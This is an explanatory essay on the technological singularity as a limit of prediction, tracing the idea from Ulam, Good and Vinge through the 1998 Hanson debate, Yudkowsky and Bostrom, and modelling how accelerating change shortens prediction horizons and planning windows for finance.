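# The technological singularity as a limit of prediction, and its use as a date in planning and finance

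## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a supposed transition in human history that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s. In his account, technology produces minds more capable than human ones, those minds take over invention, and people living beforehand cannot foresee the results. Most people who discuss the idea now assume that the new minds would be artificial intelligence (AI), but Vinge also allowed for computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain.

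Other writers have used the same word for a general speeding-up of technology, for a runaway process in which machines design better machines, and even for a quantity that becomes infinite. The differences matter for planning. A pension fund could use a date or an estimate of how fast the economy will grow, but it is not obvious how it could use a warning that forecasts will stop working after some point.

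### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea that technological progress speeds up is older than the term "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-range technological forecasting, traces the idea back to 1904, when the American writer Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration".

The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least to his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after his friend's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence does not mention thinking machines.

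The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes, so it gives neither a date nor a speed.

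Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He conceded that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He mentioned prediction only in passing, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

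Vinge's main point was one that Good had made only in passing. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and said the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". As evidence, he wrote that science-fiction writers who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead already needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

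A decade later, Vinge (1993) gave the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments much faster still would open a similar gap, and Vinge called the transition "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He cited both von Neumann and Good but differed from each. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. In his view, Good had foreseen the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

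### What Vinge borrowed from physics

In a 1998 reply to commentaries collected by the economist Robin Hanson, Vinge explained that he took the term "singularity" by metaphor from general relativity and, ultimately, from mathematical modelling. He wanted "the idea of a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He denied that anything becomes infinite, though the word is likely to suggest this to readers who know it from mathematics, and he admitted that this suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness.

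Newton's law of gravity is an example of what he had in mind. The force between two point masses is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so the formula gives an infinite force at zero distance. Physicists don't expect to measure an infinite force, because real bodies have size and collide first. The infinity marks where the formula no longer applies. Sandberg makes the same comparison for growth in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, where he says that a model that runs to infinity may still fit the present well, but that the infinity probably means some factor outside the model will take over before then.

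The mathematical object itself, a finite-time singularity, takes one line to write:

x(t) = A / (t_s − t)

Here x is the growing quantity, t is time, A is a constant, and t_s is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. If A is 100 and t_s is year 100, then x is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 in year 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, for example by doubling every ten years, becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

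The difference comes from feedback. Differentiating the formula gives dx/dt = x²/A, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. Sandberg discusses the general equation dx/dt = g·x^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures the strength of the feedback. In this equation, x reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is greater than 1 and never does otherwise.

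The formula's one famous use was in 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted it to two thousand years of world population and obtained a t_s of Friday 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. Sandberg notes that population has not followed the curve since 1970, so the model failed more than half a century before its predicted date. A good fit to past data and a date exact to the day did not make the forecast reliable.

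Whether self-improving machines would follow such a curve depends on how long each generation takes and how much it gains, two numbers missing from Good's argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a process that runs in generations reaches a singularity in this sense exactly when the durations of the generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published an example in 1996 that meets both conditions, and Chalmers quotes it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, after which speed would be infinite. If every generation took a full year instead, no amount of improvement per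 generation would produce a singularity in this sense. Chalmers adds that known physics rules out the infinite version, though speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range.

### Nine meanings and three schools

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. They fall roughly into claims about an event, a rate of change or a limit of knowledge.

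| Meaning | The claim | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, with economic and social change to match | A rate |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | A rate |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | A rate |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds appear that exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual task | An event |
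| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from present knowledge and experience | A limit of knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | An event |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis comes | An event |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | A rate |
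| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | A rate |

Only one of the nine meanings concerns knowledge, and Sandberg credits it to Vinge. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, but that the word "singularity" has led many to assume every meaning involves it and to dismiss them all as unphysical.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky grouped views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

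- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates what is coming. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can date the arrival of AI "with fair precision".
- **Event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far, and technology will soon improve on them, which makes the future different in kind. In the strong form, knowing what a smarter mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
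- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. In the strong form each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a chain reaction, and the climb to superintelligence is very fast though not necessarily smooth.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can make that forecast, because it would require outguessing a superior mind. If there is an intelligence explosion, the old curve no longer holds, because the designers now think at the speed of transistors. The event-horizon and explosion schools also conflict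 with each other, because anybody who expects a rapid climb toward the physical limits has predicted something about the world after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

A forecaster can still give a date by extending the smooth curve only up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence and making no predictions about what follows. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based a range of years on the trend in computer hardware and treated what came after as unknowable. This position is consistent, but it requires the curve to hold right up to the threshold. Machines that do a large part of the design work could bend the curve well before any of them surpasses people. Even if the date is right, it marks only where the forecast stops, so the forecast can't guide plans for the years after it.

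### An event, a rate and a limit of knowledge

"The singularity" can mean the arrival of superintelligence, a change in the rate of growth, or a limit on prediction. Each can occur without the other two, and Sandberg's survey contains a model for each case. In one, machine ability rises by the same amount every year while human ability stays constant. Machines spend a long time far below people, then cross the narrow human range and become superintelligent without any acceleration. In Hanson's fit to the history of the world economy, only the growth rate changes. Output doubled every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with no new kind of mind involved. Hamacher's model shows prediction failing by itself in an ordinary market, where quantity sets price and price sets the next quantity. With some supply and demand curves, small errors in the starting figures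 grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail even though no trader is superhuman and no technology is improving.

Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, linked faster change to an end of familiar life. Good linked an event to a rate of change. Vinge combined the event, the rate and the limit of knowledge, and treated the event as the cause. Philosophers have since tended to drop the limit of knowledge from the definition. Chalmers treats Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning and "unpredictable consequences" as a loose one. Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as self-improving AI that leads to a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which human fate depends largely on dealings with artificial agents. A person could accept that description and still expect to forecast a good deal. Executives have moved in the same direction. *Will AI kill us all---or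 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that in 2025 Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared it past the horizon. They use the horizon to mean a point of no return, which is a claim about an event.

Vinge's statements vary in strength. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". By 1998 he based his case on a weaker claim, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though his intuition still favoured the stronger one.

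### Four terms for planning

A *prediction horizon* can be measured as how far into the future forecasts on a given question remain better than guesses. Weather forecasts, for example, beat guessing about whether it will rain tomorrow, but not about whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months away. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the horizon by only about 6.6 days, because a tenfold increase in error takes a little over three doublings. The horizon also depends on the question. Anyone can predict now that London will be warmer in July than in January for decades to come.

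A *planning window* is the period over which a person or organisation can usefully commit money and effort in advance. A commuter with a secure job buys an annual rail ticket, while one whose contract ends in three months buys monthly tickets, even if next year's timetable is already out. The window depends on how hard a commitment is to undo as well as on what the planner can foresee, so it may differ from the prediction horizon.

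A *discount rate* is the percentage by which someone marks down a payment for each year of waiting. A person who values £105 in a year the same as £100 today has a discount rate of 5 per cent.

*Present value* is what a future payment is worth today after that marking-down. For a payment F that arrives in n years, at a yearly discount rate r,

PV = F / (1 + r)^n

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a promise to give a newborn £1,000 on her twentieth birthday is worth about £377 today. The calculation needs a sum, a date and a rate. Putting a date on the Singularity would affect the date in the calculation, and faster growth would affect the rate. If prediction fails, the sum cannot be estimated, because nobody can say what £1,000 will buy in twenty years or whether anyone will be able to pay it.

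## Whether the future beyond superintelligence is unpredictable

If Vinge was right in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, then no forecast that runs past it is worth paying for. The argument for his claim usually takes a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Once it exists, it will drive events.
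3. Predicting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as intelligent.
4. So nobody today can predict anything that happens after superintelligence arrives.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. If all three premises are true, people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do or anything that depends on it. They can still predict facts that depend on nobody's decisions, such as the half-life of carbon-14. The second premise, that superintelligence will drive events, is itself a forecast about the period after superintelligence arrives, so anyone who accepts it can't consistently hold that the period is wholly unknowable. A more defensible conclusion is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will decide. Whether that is true depends on the premise about prediction, and how much of the future it covers depends on how far superintelligence drives events.

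### Whether superintelligence will come and take charge

Much of the early criticism comes from a single exchange. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but I. J. Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge answered every commentator, and the argument then moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group optimistic about what technology could do for human life. Anyone could join in there from 6 to 20 September.

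Vinge did not treat the arrival of superintelligence as certain. In his replies, he called it "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued. In one of the fifteen mailing list posts collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked possible futures by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very fast transition first, followed by a future in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of very large software systems.

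Vinge described this failure with a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold increase in hardware power brings three units of effectiveness, six units require a millionfold increase and twelve require a trillionfold increase. He did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

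Philosophers have argued more about how quickly superintelligence would emerge than about whether it would. In support of an intelligence explosion, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet he could design a computer and the average person could design nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that such a case shows large returns to intelligence at one level, whereas the argument needs them at every level up to superintelligence. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. The unpredictability argument doesn't need the strong version either. Its first premise would still be true if superintelligence took fifty years to emerge from ordinary research, though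 people would have longer to study the new minds as they developed.

The premise that superintelligence will drive events met more resistance in 1998. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. He argued that those who did take part would still need supplies and protection, and so would have to deal with everyone else. Vinge disagreed, because he thought such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Max More, another commentator, argued that even very fast thinkers would need the cooperation of slower ones and would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

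The physicist Michael Nielsen compared people's position relative to superhumans to that of bacteria, which humans have never dominated. Vinge found it plausible that people and superhumans could share territory in this way. He added that superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, listed further reasons why superintelligences might leave human affairs alone. He gave a "moderate" probability to two of them: that the superintelligences would escape from this universe and leave people an untouched world, or that they would decide no goal had any value and stop acting. He called the page a series of educated guesses, and the list also served to show novelists how people and superintelligences could appear in the same story. The list is weak evidence about what will happen, but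 it does show that superintelligence could exist while ordinary economic relationships, such as the effect of harvests on bread prices, continued to hold.

More's point about waiting matters more for planning because it doesn't require superintelligences to leave or lose interest. They could gain control over events gradually, changing software in days but taking years to change power stations. If so, forecasts about different parts of the economy would fail at different times.

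### Predicting moves and predicting results

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Yudkowsky's post on the three schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates this premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, a person must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

A chess beginner cannot predict every move Deep Blue would make in every position. If she could, she could play the same moves herself and win as often as Deep Blue, so she would not be a beginner. This proof is sound, but it rules out only predicting every move. A beginner can still predict some of them, such as when Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move.

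The beginner can also foretell the result. If Deep Blue plays her neighbour, who learned the rules last week, she should expect Deep Blue to win even though she has no idea how. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. So as the stronger player improves, the beginner becomes more certain of the result, even though the moves are no easier to guess and probably harder.

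Yudkowsky later named this state of mind after Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article he helped write for the explanatory website Arbital, describes people as less confident of a very capable program's exact actions and more confident of where those actions will lead. It explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

An observer can be sure of a result without being sure of any of the moves that produce it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. The observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On every turn, she has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

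Some invented numbers show where the difference comes from. The observer's estimate of the chance of winning is a sum over the possible moves m:

P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(win | the player chose m)

Suppose an observer gives three possible moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and, from her own reading of the board, expects them to lead to a win 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time. RandomBlue picks its move by lot with those probabilities, so she puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.39. If Deep Blue chooses the odd-looking third move, however, she should conclude that she has misread the board, because Deep Blue compared that move with the others and preferred it. She might then put the chance of a win at 95 per cent whichever move Deep Blue chooses, which makes its overall chance 0.95. The move probabilities are the same for both players, but the chances of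 winning after each move differ because only Deep Blue's choice is evidence that the move is good.

The third premise is therefore true of exact actions but false of at least some results. Arbital notes an exception for very simple domains, where people can predict even exact actions if they already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence will only draw against a careful child.

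Predicting who will win a game is easier than predicting how it will be played, though. A beginner who can safely bet on Deep Blue to win still can't be sure that its queen will be on the board at move thirty, because a strong player gives up a queen whenever doing so wins. An investor trying to predict what a particular company will be worth after superintelligence arrives has a similar problem.

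### What the forecaster has to know instead

Chess also makes prediction unusually easy. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, the rules never change, and there is only one opponent. Outside chess, a forecaster has to find out what the system's goal is, what rules apply, and how many opponents it has.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns. He has to believe that his friend wants to take him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city, but he doesn't have to know the streets himself. If he didn't know whether she meant to drive to the airport or the beach, he could infer from her skill only that they would probably end up where she wanted to go.

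The goal therefore matters more than the gap in intelligence. A forecaster who knew what a superintelligence wanted, and knew that nothing could stop it, could predict much about the outcome. One who did not know its goal could predict much less, but still something. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. Someone who found superconducting cables inside it could still infer that the machine carried electrical power efficiently, because power is useful for almost any purpose. By the same reasoning, a forecaster can expect a superintelligence to want energy and materials without knowing what it wants them for.

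Evenly matched rivals make the forecast harder again. If Deep Blue plays an equally strong machine, D is zero and the Elo formula gives ½, no better than a coin toss. The beginner knows both players' goals and that both are very good, but this doesn't help her predict the result. A world with several evenly matched superintelligences that had incompatible goals could be unpredictable in this way, even if people knew exactly what those goals were.

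### Bostrom's tracks

In the 1998 exchange, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, also distinguished the event, the rate (which he called "verticality") and the limit of knowledge. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought the question purely verbal, but he regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because he thought this tended to create a mental block.

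Bostrom also pointed out that Vinge was making the strong claim that people cannot know anything about the world after superintelligence, rather than the modest one that they know little about it. Bostrom offered several predictions that he thought could be made with reasonable confidence. One was that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Another was that if there were several independent, competing agents, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might not be several.

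Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". It holds that the people who build the first superintelligence should be able to influence its values, and that its technology will give it great power to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold at the time. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world with as much as possible of what that value counts as good. Under the hypothesis, once events start down a track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), which he revised during the last days of the mailing-list discussion, Bostrom also proposed a new kind of philosophy "whose aim is prediction".

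Bostrom recognised that a forecaster who knew the right track might still not know what the world would look like. If the dominant value were pleasure, for example, somebody would have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, and nobody today could imagine how the resulting experiences would feel. He accepted that superintelligences might in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought many useful predictions would still be possible.

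The weak point of the hypothesis is Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. But he also argued that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, such as turning all the matter in the universe into park benches. If the creators can fail to give it their values, the list of tracks has to include goals that nobody chose, and there is no obvious reason for that list to be short. The hypothesis is therefore useful for forecasting only to someone who already has good grounds to think the creators will succeed.

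Bostrom's other argument is that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, then nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Suppose a government is choosing between a cautious research programme and a reckless one. It should add each programme's expected value before superintelligence arrives to its expected value afterwards, and compare the totals. If the government knows nothing about how its choice affects the later period, it has no reason to assign the two programmes different values for that period. The comparison then depends only on the earlier period, and the government might as well choose the cheaper programme.

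This shows that hardly anyone believes the strongest version of the claim, though it does not prove that prediction is possible, since a claim can be true and have unwelcome consequences. Vinge himself did not believe the strongest version. In his replies, he wrote that if the transition is gradual, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death", which implies that he thought people could learn something useful in advance.

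### Hanson's fog and the goldfish

Vinge liked to say that superhumans would be to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature understands anything about those well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a few things and general systems that can express a very wide range, and people are already general systems. Hanson added that groups of people understand and manage things that no individual could, so humanity is not limited to what one brain can do. He saw no sharp barrier like the "opaque wall across the future" that Vinge had described, and thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

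In a post collected by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney, a contributor to the mailing list, used insects to make a different argument. Insects probably understand nothing, but their built-in model of the world often predicts people correctly on the few points that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches live successfully around people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

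The comparison offers only limited comfort, because people would meet superintelligence without the kind of history that made butterflies cautious. Natural selection shaped that caution over a very long time by killing the butterflies that got things wrong. Even a cockroach that copes well with kitchens cannot foresee a new insecticide.

Hanson's argument also has a gap, because understanding something is not the same as predicting it in time. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions a second, and a clerk with a copy of its instructions can examine one a minute. The clerk can understand everything the program does and work out its next move exactly, but he would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of its work. A post in an earlier thread, *Re: The Singularity*, allows for this while arguing that people could understand superintelligence in detail. Their understanding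 might be out of date by the time they reached it, as if an old processor were trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

The two sides also stated their disagreement most clearly in that thread, from July 1998. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whether his own forecasts about 2098 would be no more accurate than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Eugene Leitl answered that this was essentially true if 2098 came after the Singularity. In his view, a forecaster could safely exclude only what broke the laws of physics, which is very little. Hanson replied that forecasts can improve without safely excluding anything, because a forecaster can work with probabilities.

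Hanson was right about this. Suppose that a bookmaker treats four outcomes as equally likely and pays £4 for every £1 staked on the correct one. Somebody who knows that one outcome has a 40 per cent chance will get back an average of £1.60 for each £1 staked on it, compared with £1 from guessing at random. She does this without ruling out any outcome, and although she loses more often than she wins. The year 2098 lies beyond the prediction horizon only if nobody can gain even a small advantage of this kind over guessing.

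His opponents doubted that such an edge would be real. Clemmensen (1998) wrote in the same thread that a paper Hanson had offered as an example of prediction from first principles rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. Leitl (1998) called long-range forecasting through decades of dramatic growth dangerous, because it gives people the illusion that they can sensibly engineer their strategies. A fund that mistook a 25 per cent chance for a 40 per cent one would bet too much, and it might do better if it recognised that it did not know the odds.

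Assigning probabilities also requires a list of outcomes. The post about understanding superintelligence notes that people in 1798 could not predict what 1898 would be like, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, so ordinary failure to predict is not new. On this reading, Vinge worried that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. A forecaster can add an entry for "something nobody has thought of" and give it, say, a 30 per cent chance, so that her probabilities still add up to 100 per cent, but she can't say what a house or a bond would be worth in that case.

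### What Vinge conceded

Vinge noticed that most critics had once doubted that people could build machines with minds equal to their own, but that most now doubted his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He fell back on his milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he said was still very credible.

Vinge kept the stronger claim. Hanson's reasoning implied that a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge answered that he did not have "any killer argument to counter this", only an intuition against it. He offered some points in support of the intuition but apologised that several depended on assumptions about superhumanity, especially analogies with distributed computer systems, in which many connected machines share the work.

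Over the previous five or ten years, however, Vinge had come to find a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. Conscious thought is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, and people do much of what they do well, including creative work, unconsciously. A superhuman might be built the same way, with a self-aware part no cleverer than a person and an enormous system underneath that sorted and combined information for it. He thought such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and that people could imagine it fairly well.

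A person might find it easy to talk to the self-aware part of a superintelligence and still be unable to predict what the rest would come up with. Similarly, a chief executive can have an ordinary mind and make decisions that rest on more analysis than anybody could follow, as Damien Sullivan observed in one of the posts collected by Finney and colleagues.

Hanson accepted the milder claim. In a post on 7 September, he wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He thought the real disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge suggested that this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. A pension fund can ignore the longer timetable, but the shorter one would put the change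 within the life of its existing contracts. Hanson thought Vinge had not argued for the short timetable, and later complained that the concept was too vague to discuss.

Finney and colleagues also include Vinge's reply to those who preferred the word "horizon", which suggests a limit that moves back as people approach it. Vinge agreed that the word would suit somebody who became superhuman along the way. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and he doubted that "us" would still be the right word for whoever came out of it. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, who is not simply an improved embryo.

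Vinge still held the strong intuition ten years later. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, includes a 2008 interview in which he said he believed more firmly than most people that we can't see beyond the event horizon, and he brought up the goldfish again. But he allowed that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter as they went. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that the transition would look smooth to those taking part, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Even if that is right, it doesn't help people who sign a thirty-year loan today, because they have to judge its terms with the minds they have now.

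### What might stay predictable

The forecasts most likely to hold are those general enough to be true whatever a superintelligence wants. It cannot break the laws of physics, though people may not yet know all of them, and the known laws allow many different outcomes. If it wants more than the available energy and materials allow, it will have to choose among its goals. If it has rivals, each will have reason to use its resources well to avoid losing ground to the others.

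Financial plans usually need more specific predictions. A pension fund that owns a warehouse near Rotterdam has to know that a court will enforce its ownership, that somebody will want the space and that the rent will buy something its members need. Scarcity means that some things will have a price if anybody still trades, but not necessarily storage space near Rotterdam.

| Feature of the world | Could it stay predictable? | Reason |
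|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Yes, as far as present physics is right | The laws of nature bind every mind, whatever it wants |
| Scarcity | Probably, though which things are scarce may change | Energy, matter and time within reach are finite, so wants that exceed them force a choice |
| Competition | Only if there are several independent agents | Rivals that waste resources lose ground; a single dominant agent would face no such pressure |
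| Institutions | No | Courts, currencies and states work because people uphold them, and a superintelligence might replace them, ignore them or keep them |
| Prices | No | A price depends on what buyers want and what producers can make, and superintelligence could change both |
| The value of particular assets | No | It depends on prices and on enforceable ownership, and also on whether anyone still has a use for that asset |

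## How accelerating change shortens the planning window

A pension fund that can't predict rents after the Singularity needs to know how far ahead it can still plan. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a seminar series on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) said that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. He said this "almost by definition, makes long-term thinking an impractical thing in a Singularity future".

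Vinge then spent the rest of the talk on long-term thinking. If the Singularity didn't happen, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal. He recommended research into longer lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would require launch costs to fall at least tenfold first. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, but the two views are consistent because a long plan keeps its value in futures without a Singularity. Suppose a town sees a 60 per cent chance that the Singularity will arrive before its new reservoir opens, and assumes the reservoir would then be useless. The town should count 40 per cent of the benefit it would otherwise expect, which might still be enough to justify building the reservoir.

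In his 1993 talk, Vinge said he thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel the problem. They had once set stories about technology millions of years ahead, but now even empires confined to the solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans. He also thought ideas were spreading faster. In the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same effect in others.

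### A fixed limit, faster change and a changing chance

Vinge concluded that the Singularity "moves closer as we accelerate". At least three different things could shorten a plan in this way.

The planning window shortens partly because time passes. If forecasts will stop working in 2050, that limit comes one year closer each year, however fast technology moves. An estimated limit moves less regularly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020, the median forecast on one forecasting site put AGI, under a definition that includes robotics, 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, although that was two years later than it had been a year earlier.

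Faster change shortens the planning window because it fits more surprises into each year. Forecasts then go out of date sooner, even if there is no point ahead beyond which prediction fails.

The chance that the Singularity arrives during a plan's lifetime can also change. After news of a breakthrough, a lender might raise its estimate of that chance for a thirty-year loan from 20 to 40 per cent overnight, before the breakthrough has affected the economy.

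A fixed limit on prediction and accelerating change call for different responses. A town that expects ordinary predictability until a fixed limit in 2050 can sign a twenty-year contract in 2028 without worrying, because the contract ends in 2048. If change is accelerating instead, the town may be unable to predict conditions through the end of even a five-year contract.

### How fast the horizon shrinks

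The effect of faster change can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose that a forecaster can see through a fixed amount of change, C, and no further. If r(s) is the rate of change at time s, her prediction horizon h at time t is the solution to

∫ r(s) ds = C, with s running from t to t + h

The integral adds up all the change between now and the horizon. If the rate is constant, h is C/r and never shrinks.

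Now suppose that the rate doubles every five years and that she can see ten years ahead at the start. Call the change in the first five years one unit. The next five years bring two units, so C is three units. A decade later, the next five years will bring four units, and she reaches her limit of three after about 4.0 years. After two decades, five years bring sixteen units, so three units take only 1.2 years. The general formula is

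h(t) = 5 × log₂(1 + 3 × 2^(−t/5))

The horizon shrinks at every date but never reaches zero, and nothing special happens on any date. There is no wall in this example.

The result is different if the rate of change heads towards infinity at a date t_s, as in a finite-time singularity. With a rate of 1/(t_s − t), the solution is

h = (t_s − t) × (1 − e^(−C))

The horizon is then a constant share of the time left before t_s. If C is about 0.405, that share is one third, so a forecaster can see ten years ahead when thirty years remain and one year ahead when three remain. In the growth formula x = A/(t_s − t), this horizon is always the point where x will have grown by half. It never reaches t_s, however close t_s is.

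| Years elapsed | Horizon if the rate doubles every five years | Horizon if the rate becomes infinite in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 27 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 30 | 0.3 years | none |

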